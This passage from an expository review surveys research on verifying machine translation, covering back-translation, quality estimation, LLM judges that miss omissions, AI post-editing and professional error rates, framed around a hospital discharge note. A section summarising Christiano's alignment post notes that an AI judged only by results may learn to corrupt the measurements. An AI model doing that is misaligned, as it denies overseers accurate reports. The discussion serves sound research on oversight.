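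The expert was confident about 209 segments, or 86.7%. A bilingual judge found 202 of those, or 96.5%, completely correct. This is far better than any result in Koehn's experiment, but the conditions were also far easier. French is close to English, and the expert had three drafts to compare, so disagreements between them could warn of errors. There was only one expert, and no non-expert corrected the same article for comparison. Schwartz also didn't have the raw machine output judged, so it isn't clear how many errors the expert removed.

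Of the seven segments that the expert wrongly trusted, four had minor faults, such as a poor choice of word or a stray space in a web address. Two contained phrases that were both wrong and bad English. The last omitted a whole clause of the French but was perfectly fluent. This was the same kind of error as the eBay one, and even an expert missed it.

### Why knowing the subject helps, and where it stops helping

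A bilingual reviewer compares the draft with what the author wrote, while an expert who can't read the source compares it with what a competent author would probably have written. The two comparisons often reveal the same errors. A Somali-speaking doctor with no English might well query the note about the antibiotic, because she knows that doctors usually want a child to finish the course. A bilingual reviewer without medical training would catch the same error by noticing the "not".

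The expert's method fails where the text contains something she couldn't have predicted. If seven days of medicine in the English becomes five in the Somali, and both are normal for that drug, her training won't help her catch the error. Nor will it help her catch a wrong appointment date or clinic name. These details are the reason for writing the note. A scientific article poses a milder version of this problem, because most of it is familiar to her but the new result is by definition something she doesn't yet know.

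An expert may also "correct" a surprising statement that the machine translated properly. None of these experiments measured how often that happens. The students in Krings's study, who filled gaps with general knowledge, show how far a plausible guess can differ from the original.

### Fluent drafts and half-known languages

Older translation software made many errors that anyone could see, such as untranslated words and broken syntax. The neural systems that replaced it from about 2016 produce much more natural text. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, by Yamada, studied how this change affects reviewers. In 2014, a group of 43 Japanese students had corrected the older Google system's translation of an English text about Steve Jobs. Yamada gave 28 similar students a 2017 translation of the same text by Google's neural system.

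The neural draft had only 10 major errors, against 31 in the old one. The students fixed a smaller share of them, 68% instead of about 77%, but their final texts were still better, with an average of 3.2 major errors left instead of 6.9. Yamada attributes the lower share to the neural draft's errors being similar to the students' own, especially in that they distorted the meaning but read as natural Japanese, and people are bad at spotting mistakes in someone else's work that they would make themselves.

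The explanation is plausible, but the data are limited. They come from one text, ten errors and two different groups of students, and Yamada concluded that the difference in correction rates was not significant.

The English text said that Gil Amelio of Apple "turned to" the company NeXT, meaning that he looked to it for help, but the machine's Japanese said that he moved there. Most students left this unchanged, although they had the English beside it. Elsewhere, the English said that Jobs "was credited" in the film *Toy Story* as an executive producer, and the machine wrote that he had joined it as a member. Several students saw a problem and changed this to say that he had invested money, which is a reasonable guess about Jobs but not what the sentence means.

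Yamada attributes both failures to weak English. These students had an intermediate-to-good score on a standard English test and could certainly read most of the text. But when they misunderstood a phrase in the same way as the machine, comparing the texts helped them no more than reading the Japanese alone would have. Dual proficiency is therefore a matter of degree. As machines get better at reading, their remaining errors will tend to be in hard phrases, which a moderately skilled reviewer is also likely to misunderstand.

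The strongest recent evidence for reading the target text alone comes from Picinini and Castilho. Four professional translators marked the errors in machine translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese, first without the English source and then, a week later, with it. The totals were close. In one set of texts, they marked an average of 24 errors without the source and 29 with it. In another set, translated by two systems, they marked 43 errors both times in the weaker system's output, and 15 without the source and 13 with it in the stronger system's. Picinini and Castilho classed 325 of the 333 errors (98%) as detectable from the Portuguese alone.

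The 98% is far higher than Robert's 18%, mostly because the two figures measure different things. The 98% covers errors of every kind, including grammar and punctuation, and is a judgement made afterwards about which ones a reader could detect. It leaves out any error that nobody reported in either round. Robert's figure is the share of known accuracy errors that revisers corrected. The four translators also knew English well, which makes it easier to recognise a mangled English phrase behind strange Portuguese.

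Picinini and Castilho wanted to know whether readers of the target text can tell a good translation system from a bad one. Missing a few errors hardly matters for that purpose, but it matters a great deal when the aim is to make one particular text safe to use. Six of the eight errors that the readers couldn't have seen were major, including the missing sentence about auctions. A hospital could reasonably use Somali-only readers to choose between two translation programs but refuse to let them approve a discharge note.

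### Is subject knowledge a third requirement?

There is good evidence for checking a translation against its source. Robert, Brunette and colleagues, and Nitzke used different designs and languages, and all found that people leave more accuracy errors when they work without the source. The size of the effect is much less certain, and most of the evidence comes from small groups.

The case for requiring a reviewer to know both languages is less direct. None of these researchers compared what was caught by reviewers who differed only in how well they knew the source language. But this gap in the evidence is small, since nobody can compare a draft with a text they can't read. Whether software could do part of that reading is a separate question. It also remains unclear how well a reviewer must know the source language, and Yamada's results with students suggest that a decent test score may not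 be enough.

There is also a case for requiring subject knowledge, but it is weaker. Mossop reviews two experiments by Künzli in which ten professional translators revised texts translated from French into German. None of them specialised in technical translation, and only one correctly settled a doubtful term in the technical text. That translator noticed that the term was a synonym for one used earlier in the text, so the others failed partly because they did not read carefully enough. The other text was legal, and four of the ten made it worse. Four translators said they were familiar with legal translation, and two of these produced the best versions, but another produced one of the worst.

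It seems right to require subject knowledge when a text is specialised, as ISO 17100 does for revisers, but wrong to accept it in place of the second language. People with each kind of knowledge catch different errors, and one person needn't have both. Schwartz proposed letting an expert handle the easy sentences and pass the doubtful ones to a bilingual colleague. That saves the colleague a lot of work, but omissions that read fluently go uncorrected because the expert never doubts those sentences. For a discharge note, it would be safer for the bilingual reviewer to compare every sentence with the original and take the doubtful medical ones to a doctor.

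## Can anything stand in for a bilingual reviewer?

A family may be ready to leave the hospital at midnight, when nobody on duty reads Somali, and the doctor must decide whether to give them a machine translation of her note. Software can translate the Somali back into a language she reads, or assess the translation's quality for her. Neither option would satisfy the US health rule, which requires a qualified human translator, though doctors already use such software.

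In a museum experiment with 452 visitors, *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that people who didn't know both languages often over-relied on machine translations, partly because they had no way to evaluate them. The patient is a poor safeguard too. Clumsy language lowers readers' trust more than wrong meaning does, according to *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, a survey of the field by Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues.

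### Four aids for someone who reads one language

Back-translation is the most familiar aid. Software translates the Somali back into English, and the doctor compares the result with what she wrote for the parents. If the machine dropped the "not" from "Do not stop the antibiotic when the fever goes," the back-translation will probably read "Stop the antibiotic when the fever goes," and she will notice.

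The second translation may also introduce an error, leading the reviewer to reject a good draft. Worse, it may hide an error in the first translation by reversing it. A machine that translates the idiom "tit for tat" word for word produces nonsense in the other language, but translating that nonsense word for word restores the original English.

Translating a text back into English can also hide errors when the software has learned what such texts usually say. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) trained a small language model to translate farm-machinery manuals back into English, using ten manuals from one manufacturer. Oksanen then planted errors in translations of two more manuals, such as changing a service interval from 30 hours to 300, or "must" to "should". Training raised the model's scores for translation quality, but the trained model hid many errors that the untrained version had shown,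 especially the weakened obligations. In the two test manuals, 69% and 42% of the passages also appeared word for word in the training manuals, so the model had probably learned to write the standard sentence regardless of the translation. Discharge notes are repetitive too, so software trained on a hospital's own notes might turn a mistaken five days of medicine back into the usual seven.

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested back-translation against three newer aids, one of which is a question-and-answer table. A language model writes questions about the English original, such as "When should you stop the antibiotic?", and answers each one twice, first from the original and then from a back-translation. The table shows the two answers side by side, in orange if they match closely and in blue if they don't. This draws the reader's attention to particular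 facts, but it hides any translation errors that the back-translation has corrected. Because the questions come from the original, they may also miss something added in the translation. The colours depend on the wording, so a harmless paraphrase can look like an error.

Error highlights come from quality estimation software, which predicts how good a translation is, or where its errors are, without a correct translation for comparison. The program reads both texts and colours suspect words in the translation as minor, major or critical errors. The doctor would see a coloured Somali word that she can't read. If the machine left out a sentence, the program has no words to colour. When the program in this experiment found no errors, participants saw a message telling them so, which is easy to mistake for a guarantee that the translation is correct.

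The last aid is a written explanation. Ki and colleagues gave the English and the translation to Llama 3, a model from Meta, and asked it to assess the quality in fewer than three sentences. The doctor would learn from a good explanation that the "not" is missing, but an explanation could also omit that error or include one that doesn't exist, and she couldn't check it because the evidence is in Somali.

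### How much the aids helped

Ki and colleagues recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and excluded one who failed both attention checks. Each participant read 20 English sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person's review first. They then decided again with the help of one aid; 18 people used each aid.

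Five bilingual annotators had determined the correct answers. They judged ten translations safe to share, although five of those had minor flaws. Of the ten they judged unsafe, nine had a critical error, usually changed or missing meaning.

| Aid | Correct before | Correct after | Good translations recognised, after | Bad translations recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
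| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Without any aid, participants recognised 73% of the good translations and 51% of the bad ones, so on the bad ones they might as well have tossed a coin. Highlights hardly changed that. One participant called them useless because they gave no hint of what the coloured words meant. (Professional translators can read those words, so highlights might serve them better.)

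Highlights were the only aid without a statistically significant gain in accuracy. But their gain of 5.4 percentage points was close to the significant 5.9-point gain for explanations, so this is weak evidence that explanations work and highlights don't. The evidence for the question-and-answer table is firmer, because people who used it ended up significantly more accurate than those who used highlights or explanations. They were not significantly more accurate than those who used back-translation, whose accuracy started lower and rose slightly more. A hospital that already uses back-translation may therefore gain little by switching to the table.

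Explanations made people more suspicious of good and bad translations alike. Compared with people who had no aid, participants who saw explanations recognised more of the bad translations but slightly fewer of the good ones. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 13.3% of decisions, against 7.2% with back-translation. They still found the explanations as helpful as other participants found the tables. One participant, who did not know Spanish, wrote that the explanations "gave me the answers".

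Even with the best aid, people would have shared nearly a third of the bad translations. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 translated sentences, 100 of them bad, and its staff do as well as the participants who used the tables. They would approve about 763 good sentences and 31 bad ones, and send the other 206 to a translator. About 4% of the approved sentences would be bad, compared with 10% of the original set, and the translator would have to read only about a fifth of the sentences. But 31 families might get a wrong instruction. The number could well be higher, because half of the translations in the experiment were bad and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

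The errors were also artificial. The researchers made each faulty translation by planting a mistake in a good human one, so the software that translated the text back had not made the error itself. In ordinary use, the same program often translates in both directions, and it may be more likely to undo its own mistakes.

An earlier experiment did use real machine errors, and back-translation performed less well overall. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), 65 physicians who knew no Chinese were shown 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. They first decided without help whether to give each translation to a patient. They then decided again, 35 with a back-translation and 30 with a label from quality-estimation software, such as "consistent with the source".

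The main score rewarded correct decisions and penalized wrong ones in proportion to the physician's confidence. It rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, a difference that could easily be chance. For the most harmful errors, though, back-translation was far better. One sentence told the patient to take two antibiotics, and bilingual physicians had rated the error in its translation as highly significant. Of the physicians with a back-translation, 94% correctly withheld the translation, compared with 53% of those with a label. For "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee," the figures were 91% and 37%. This was partly because the software had labeled two of the nine most harmful translations as consistent with the source.

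Part of back-translation's advantage may have come from making physicians more suspicious of translations in general. Those who used it did worse than the label group on adequate translations, and a doctor who rejects everything will catch every dangerous sentence. A doctor who rejects a good sentence can call a translator if one is available by phone, but otherwise the family may go home with no written instructions.

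Back-translation can also make people more confident in the translations they produce without improving their quality. Zouhar and colleagues found this in a 2021 experiment, which Carpuat and colleagues describe.

### A second model as the checker

A hospital could also leave the judgement to a second model that can process both languages, as one Wikipedia translation project has done. The model might then send only the doubtful passages to a person.

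Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tried this on Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon, which few people can translate. Three language models translated 15,493 passages into English, and a panel of stronger models scored the translations for risk. In a sample of 3,000, the 10% scored riskiest contained 81.6% of the major errors. An expert with time to read only that 10% would not see the other 18.4%. Back-translation added little.

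Models had also decided what counted as a major error in that sample, using an existing human translation. This could make a panel of models look better than it was, but the panel's scores remained the best signal when Metzger judged 500 translations personally. A panel of models from the same class as the translating models did clearly worse. So a hospital that already translates with the strongest model it can get may have no suitable model left to judge the translations.

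Oksanen also trained a direct checker, which read the English and the translation together. It detected most of the planted errors, including many that the trained back-translator had hidden, but it was weak at detecting changed units, which a simple rule comparing numbers and units caught. On real Finnish translations, most of the checker's alerts were false. Someone who reads only English can't tell which alerts to ignore, so a bilingual reviewer would still have to check them.

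### Why omissions are harder

Model checkers have particular trouble noticing when something has been left out. The clearest evidence comes from clinical notes. Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that draft a note from a recorded consultation, and companies check the drafts with a "judge", a second model that compares the note with the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. Fox works for Composo, which runs such a judge.

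The eight judges differed in their instructions, their form of answer and the number of times they ran. When the error was an added or altered statement, they rated the flawed note below the error-free version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, the figure was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

In practice, a judge sees a single note, without a complete version to compare it with. Under those conditions, none of the eight judges could tell notes with omissions from complete notes while keeping false alarms at a tolerable rate. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

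Fox and colleagues think the reason is that an omission, such as a missing allergy, leaves no phrase in the note for a judge to compare with the transcript, whereas a wrong dose does. They therefore had the model first list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one was in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both usually failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

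The question-and-answer table works in much the same way. It is used to check whether a fact from the original appears in the translation, rather than to ask whether anything is missing. That may be part of why it did well, though only two of the ten bad translations in that experiment had omissions.

To keep costs realistic, the eight judges ran without the extended reasoning that current models can do. Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a model from another family that had to use extended reasoning. One of these designs caught about 20% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on less than 4% of complete notes. That catch rate is still low, but it suggests that the size of the weakness depends on the model and its settings.

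Models can miss omissions even when they have the full original. In AbsenceBench, a 2025 test, models received a document and an edited copy, and they were good at finding insertions but much worse at finding deletions. Omissions should still be easier to find in a translation than in a clinical note, because a translation should normally keep everything, while a doctor may sensibly leave small talk out of a note. A program can also match a translation to its original sentence by sentence.

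The same weakness appeared in a test of AI peer review. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general models and two commercial reviewing tools between March and June 2026. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, because they often missed different errors. The remaining seven were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system noted that it was missing.

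These systems saw only the altered papers, so they were in a similar position to someone reading a translation without its source. Newer models might find some of the seven. The more lasting lesson is that several different checkers catch more errors than one does, but combining their comments makes more work for an editor. The systems in Litvak's ranking made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers. Many of these must overlap, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. An editor would have had to sort through hundreds of comments per paper to find the planted errors.

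### A second model as the editor

A model can also correct the draft itself. *AI Post-Editing in Production* (Nunziatini and Speroni, 2026) evaluates a system in which a language model edits a machine translation, guided by style rules and by similar passages that people have already translated and checked. Both authors work for Welocalize, which sells the system.

Sixty professional translators judged a sample of 6,618 segments translated from English into ten languages, without knowing which system had produced each translation. They put the edited version of Google's translation in the top rank 57% of the time and the unedited version 44%. The edited version had about 23% fewer errors and about a third fewer major or critical ones.

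The comparison is somewhat unfair because Google's system had no access to the style rules or earlier translations. But the same language model had those resources when it translated directly from the English, and it did no better than Google overall. So the second pass over an existing draft probably helped in itself.

The result was less encouraging in the company's usual workflow, where the editor often starts from an old translation of a similar sentence. The output had slightly more major and critical errors than unedited Google Translate. These near matches made up 19% of the segments but had 33% of the severe errors. Nunziatini and Speroni suggest that the model may preserve or amplify problems in unreliable input. An old translation of a nearly identical sentence can be fluent but wrong in one detail.

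For medical devices, the better version still averaged 0.22 severe errors per segment. The translators rated only machine versions, with no human translations or human-edited drafts for comparison. The experiment therefore supports adding an AI editor to machine translation, but it can't show whether that editor could replace a bilingual person.

### When nobody knows both languages

All of these experiments relied on someone who knew both languages, if only to decide which translations were wrong. In *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020), Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), considered what happens without such a person.

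Christiano imagines a language model trained on large amounts of English and Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*. No text exists in both languages, and nobody speaks both. The model becomes fluent in each, so it has presumably learned enough to translate between them. The problem is how to train it to translate as well as it can. A good translator would also explain what has no equivalent and admit doubt, for example by describing a Klingon word as the name of a small animal, perhaps like a frog.

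Methods for learning translation without matched texts already existed, but Christiano doubted that they used everything a model had learned, and they didn't describe the model's uncertainty. The usual way to train a model on human preferences is to have people choose the better of two answers, but here they can't choose because they don't know Klingon.

Another proposal, debate, has two models argue in front of a human judge. Suppose one claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". The evidence is spread over thousands of sentences, and the debaters must agree on what the other words in a sentence mean before they can use it. The models may not even be able to cite the sentences, just as a person who speaks Spanish well can't list everything they read or heard that taught them a word.

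Christiano's larger concern is that the same difficulty will arise wherever a model learns from data something that no person knows. Hiring better experts won't help in those cases, because no expert has the knowledge. If a model predicts that a business plan will make money but can't show why, its user can ignore the prediction and perhaps lose out to competitors, or act on it and wait for the results. He argues that judging AI only by results is risky because people can't measure everything they care about and a system may learn to corrupt the measurements.

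He suggests an approach he calls a "vague hope", in which a second model, the helper, explains Klingon phrases to a person. The person uses the explanations to predict the next word in a Klingon text, and the helper is rewarded during training when the predictions are good. The person then uses the same helper to judge translations.

One reader objected that the helper could give away the answer. If the next word is Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could describe a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. The person would predict the word correctly but learn nothing about the text. Christiano had acknowledged a version of this problem in the post. The scheme depends on favouring helpers that really explain, and he had no credible way to specify which ones do.

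Other readers suggested having the model write an English–Klingon dictionary, or having two models write rival dictionaries and debate which is more useful for a given passage. Christiano replied that a dictionary leaves out most of what a speaker knows, and that someone with only a dictionary translates Spanish badly. If the dictionary is replaced by a helper that answers questions, and the helper's usefulness is measured by how well people predict the next word, the suggestion becomes his own proposal. He agreed that he had been a little too pessimistic about translation in particular, where a rough rule that the helper should mostly explain what terms mean might be enough.

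Researchers who hope to translate whale communication have no bilingual reviewer to check their work. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) argue from mathematical models that translation without any matched texts may be possible if the communication system is complex enough. Researchers would still need a way to tell whether a translator worked.

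*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a test that needs only the English output. The software translates a conversation one turn at a time, because a model that saw the whole conversation could invent a coherent story. The tester then checks whether the translated turns make more sense in their original order than shuffled. In trials on human languages with little data and on invented languages, the results agreed closely with a standard evaluation that used correct translations.

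The shuffle test could help someone choose between two translation programs when nobody available can check the language. It would be of little use to the doctor at midnight, because the sentences in her note would follow one another just as sensibly if the "not" were missing from the one about the antibiotic.

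## Is reviewed machine translation more accurate than translation from scratch?

A hospital's Somali translator can correct a machine's draft of a discharge note or translate the English herself. Correcting is usually quicker, and for short medical notes, readers seem to rate the results about as highly. It is much less certain that corrected drafts contain fewer errors, because few researchers have counted errors in both kinds of translation, and most of those who did used translation systems that are now obsolete.

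### A trial with real discharge notes

Brewster and colleagues obtained three versions of each of their twenty notes in each language: GPT-4o's raw translation, a professional's translation from scratch, and GPT-4o's translation corrected by a professional. LanguageLine, a commercial translation company, supplied the professionals. Different professionals did the translating and the correcting, so nobody corrected a note they had already translated.

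Forty-two people who knew both languages then rated the translations: 12 linguists from another company, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers. They saw each translation with the English note, in random order and without knowing who or what had produced the translation. They scored each translation from 1 to 5 for overall quality, how well it preserved the meaning, and the risk that an error would harm the patient. The linguists also scored fluency and adequacy (whether all the information was there).

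In Armenian, the raw machine version averaged 2.4 for overall quality, the professional version 3.6 and the edited version 3.9. The difference between the professional and edited versions was small but statistically significant (p = 0.01). In Bengali, the raw machine version scored about the same as the professional version (3.6 against 3.5), and the edited version scored higher than the professional one. In Spanish, the edited version averaged 4.7 for adequacy and the professional version 4.3.

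| Language | Edited version's overall quality, against professional | Agreement between raters (1 = perfect) | Minutes to edit | Minutes to translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Similar | 0.50 | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | Higher | 0.77 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | Higher | 0.53 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | Similar | 0.58 | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | Similar | 0.61 | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | Higher | 0.55 | 9.0 | 16.5 |

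Across all six languages, raters preferred the edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional version 28.4%. The rest chose the raw machine version or had no preference. Editing took an average of 7.1 minutes per note, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch. The time saved was statistically significant in every language except Armenian.

Somali was the exception on quality. The edited version did about as well as the professional version overall, but the linguists rated it lower for adequacy and fluency. Raters also chose the professional version slightly more often (42.5% against 38.3%), although chance could easily explain that gap.

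The editing times suggest one possible reason. GPT-4o's Armenian and Somali drafts got the worst ratings of the six, so both should have needed a lot of work. Editing took 11.2 minutes per note in Armenian but only 3.9 in Somali. The Somali editor may have left too much of the draft unchanged, but this is a guess, since some people work faster than others.

### How far to trust the ratings

Ratings don't count errors, so an average of 3.9 could come from many small blemishes or from a few dangerous mistakes in otherwise excellent notes. The score for risk of harm is closer to what a hospital needs to know, and on that score too the edited versions did as well as the professional ones, or better, in most languages. But the raters could only mark down errors they noticed. If the editor missed a dropped "not" in a fluent sentence, the raters, who were in effect a second set of bilingual reviewers,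 might well have missed it too.

Agreement among the raters was also good only for Armenian and moderate for the other languages. Disagreement makes real differences harder to detect, so "similar" in the table means that Brewster and colleagues found no significant difference, not that they showed the two versions were equally good. Some significant differences may also be due to chance, because five scales and six languages allowed up to thirty comparisons between edited and professional versions, and Brewster and colleagues did not adjust for their number. Chance alone would make one or two of thirty look significant.

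The trial tested each language on only twenty notes of about 75 words, or roughly 1,500 words of English. The number of linguists may matter more. The paper describes each version as the work of "a professional linguist", and if one person did all the translating in a language and another did all the editing, the trial compared two people as much as two methods.

The professional translations also seem to have lacked the check by a second person that ISO 17100 requires, although Brewster and colleagues call them the reference standard. A revised professional translation might have matched or beaten the edited version, though it would have cost more and widened the time gap between the two. If LanguageLine does routinely check its translations, the edited version's result is more impressive than it looks, because it was compared with translations that had already been checked.

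The drafts date from December 2024. To imitate a busy clinician, the researchers gave GPT-4o one simple prompt and used its first answer. A current model would presumably give the editor a better draft, especially in Armenian and Somali. The trial is therefore a poor guide to the quality of raw machine translation today, but it is still useful evidence that a professional can bring a bad draft up to a professional standard. In Armenian, that meant raising it by a point and a half.

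### How many errors do professionals make?

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) shows why professional translations should not be assumed correct and used as the standard for judging other translations. The study used 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families, divided into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. A commercial agency and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated every section into four languages.

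Other professional translators then scored every section without knowing how it was produced. They counted an error as clinically impactful if it could delay or impair care or harm the patient. In one example, a warning to check the position of a feeding tube became a warning about a "test tube". In another, patients were told to expect "changes in poetry" after surgery, where the English had "changes in sensation".

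| Language | Professional sections with a clinically impactful error | Machine sections with one | Share of those machine sections an editor must fix to match the professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | None |
| Vietnamese | 14% | 41% | 67% |
| Chinese | 20% | 52% | 62% |
| Somali | 13% | 92% | 86% |

Martos and colleagues did not test edited machine translation, so the last column is calculated from their counts and assumes that the editor never spoils a correct section. The editor's task depends heavily on the language. In Spanish, an editor who corrected even one bad section would beat the professionals, while in Somali the editor would have to correct 117 of 136 bad sections to match them.

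In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, translators caught 54% of the bad sections and researchers caught 72%. An editor who fixed 54% would fall short in all three of the harder languages, while one who fixed 72% would pass in Vietnamese and Chinese but not in Somali. The comparison is rough because the participants worked into French and because a bad section may contain several errors, all of which the editor has to fix.

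Families receive whole documents, and the share of professional translations with errors is higher when counted by document than by section. In Chinese, 20 of the 34 professional translations and 30 of the machine translations contained at least one clinically impactful error. In Somali, the figures were 11 and 33. In Spanish, they were 4 and 8, even though each method produced ten sections with such errors, because the professionals' errors fell in fewer documents. The Spanish difference could be due to chance (p = 0.22).

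These counts also depend on judgement. Usually a single translator scored each section, and some translators may have recognised the machine translations by their style. Azure AI Translator is a dedicated translation program, which the hospital chose partly because its staff feared a language model would invent things. The 92% for Somali is therefore weak evidence of how current language models perform. The figures for professionals should stay relevant for longer.

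Martos and colleagues set a stricter standard than Brewster and colleagues for judging machine translation as good as professional translation. They decided in advance that the machine could score at most 0.2 points below the professionals on a five-point scale. Spanish machine translation met that limit for adequacy and severity of errors. It clearly failed for fluency and narrowly failed for meaning, although the difference in meaning was not statistically significant. Some of the "similar" results in the discharge-note trial might also fail such a test.

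### Why the early experiments disagreed

Researchers have compared post-editing with translation from scratch since at least the late 2000s, mostly on software manuals, and two early experiments had opposite results. In *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Plitt and Masselot (2010) had twelve people spend two days translating material from the software company Autodesk from English into four languages. The texts translated from scratch had more errors than the post-edited ones. In *Productivity and quality in MT post-editing*, Guerberof (2009) tested eight professional translators and found 26% more errors in the post-edited segments than in those translated from scratch. O'Curran's *Translation Quality in Post-Edited versus Human-Translated Segments* includes both results in its review of the early work.

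Plitt and Masselot's system was trained on a large set of the company's own translations, so its drafts probably used the terms and phrasing that the company's checkers expected. Guerberof's test was smaller, and a few careless translators could have changed its result. But the two experiments differed in too many ways to show which difference affected the results.

In a later study, *Quality is in the eyes of the reviewer*, Guerberof (publishing as Guerberof Arenas) had 24 professionals translate software text from English into Spanish, some segments from scratch and others by correcting machine drafts. This time the segments translated from scratch had more errors. Three reviewers marked 309, 287 and 352 errors in them, against 171, 173 and 232 in the post-edited segments, which contained almost the same number of words. The machine drafts were good, with an average human rating of 4.5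 out of 5, and the system had been trained on nearly two million words from the same field. Both the system and the number of translators had changed since the 2009 study, so either could explain the reversal.

The totals hide something more important for a discharge note. The first reviewer's errors, sorted by kind, look like this:

| Kind of error | Translated from scratch | Post-edited |
|---|---|---|
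| Meaning changed, added or left out | 30 | 43 |
| Terminology | 89 | 32 |
| Grammar, spelling and punctuation | 124 | 64 |
| Style | 53 | 21 |
| Formatting | 3 | 11 |

The post-edited segments had fewer errors of terminology, language and style, but more errors of accuracy and formatting. All 32 mistranslations that this reviewer found in the two groups were in post-edited text, and the other two reviewers also found mistranslations most often there. A software company might accept a few more mistranslations in exchange for consistent terminology, but a hospital shouldn't. However, one reviewer's count is weak evidence that post-editing makes accuracy worse, and the second reviewer found most of the omissions and similar errors in the segments translated from scratch.

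The reviewers were also told which segments had come from the machine, and they agreed with one another much less about those than about the human translations. Guerberof Arenas suspects that knowing the origin influenced them.

O'Curran avoided that problem by hiding from the reviewers how each segment was produced. Six translators for the agency Welocalize worked on help text for security software, and the post-edited segments had slightly fewer errors per word in all three target languages. The rate of accuracy errors was nearly the same, with nine in about 6,100 post-edited words and three in about 1,900 words translated from scratch. The human translations contained only ten errors in total, so one more or one fewer would noticeably change the result.

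Translators' experience may also matter, since people who translate badly from scratch have more to gain from a decent draft. Post-editing did better in two experiments by García, but the participants were trainee translators in the first and students in the second.

In a 2009 experiment by Fiederer and O'Brien, which Guerberof Arenas summarises, eleven raters gave post-edited sentences higher marks for accuracy than human translations, and equal marks for clarity. Yet they preferred the human translation for 63% of the sentences, apparently because they liked its style. If readers can prefer the less accurate text, the fact that 46.5% preferred edited discharge notes gives a hospital little evidence about accuracy, even though that result favours editing.

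### Does a better draft lead to a better final text?

Better machine translation will make reviewed translations more accurate if the quality of the draft limits the quality of the editor's final text, but will mainly save time if a good editor reaches the same standard from any draft. Minder and colleagues found some support for each possibility, in different groups of editors.

Each text's score was 100 minus its error penalty points per 100 words of English. The raw drafts averaged 61.7. Texts edited by translators averaged 77.9 and those edited by researchers 87.2, so the translators had removed about two-fifths of the penalty points and the researchers about two-thirds.

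Of the three systems, eTranslation was the weakest. When the translators edited its drafts, their final texts also scored fairly low, but the researchers' final texts did not seem to suffer from the weaker drafts.

The amount of editing may explain this. On drafts from the best system, DeepL, the translators made about 7 changes per 100 words and the researchers about 14. On eTranslation's drafts, the translators made about 11 and the researchers about 24. The researchers responded to bad drafts with much more rewriting, while the translators stayed closer to what the machine had given them. Translators learn to make only necessary changes when post-editing, as Minder and colleagues point out, but the translators may also have lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong. (These figures cover a larger collection of texts, and the two groups did not edit all the same ones.)

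Better drafts did not always lead to better final texts. DeepL produced the best drafts, but another system's drafts scored higher on average after editing, 89.7 against 84.5. The researchers could also edit translations of their own papers, whereas few hospitals could have the doctor who wrote the note correct its Somali translation.

A higher score did not necessarily mean greater accuracy, either. Minder and colleagues conclude that the researchers' texts had better language and terminology, while the translators' were more faithful to the content of the English. Omissions were among the researchers' most frequent errors but not among the translators'. This conclusion rests partly on the share of each group's errors that concerned meaning, so the translators may not have left fewer such errors in total. The conclusion still fits Guerberof Arenas's counts, in which the text with fewer errors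 overall was not clearly more accurate.

### What can an editor add to a very good draft?

The systems in most of these experiments were plainly worse than a professional translator, at least in some languages, but newer systems may not be. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which people judge translation systems. In some language pairs, the judges also mark errors in a human translation as if it were another system's output.

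Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected those results. In 2022 and 2023, the human translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it came first in none of three:

| Language pair, 2024 | Rank of the human translation | Its segments with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| English to German (two translations) | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% |

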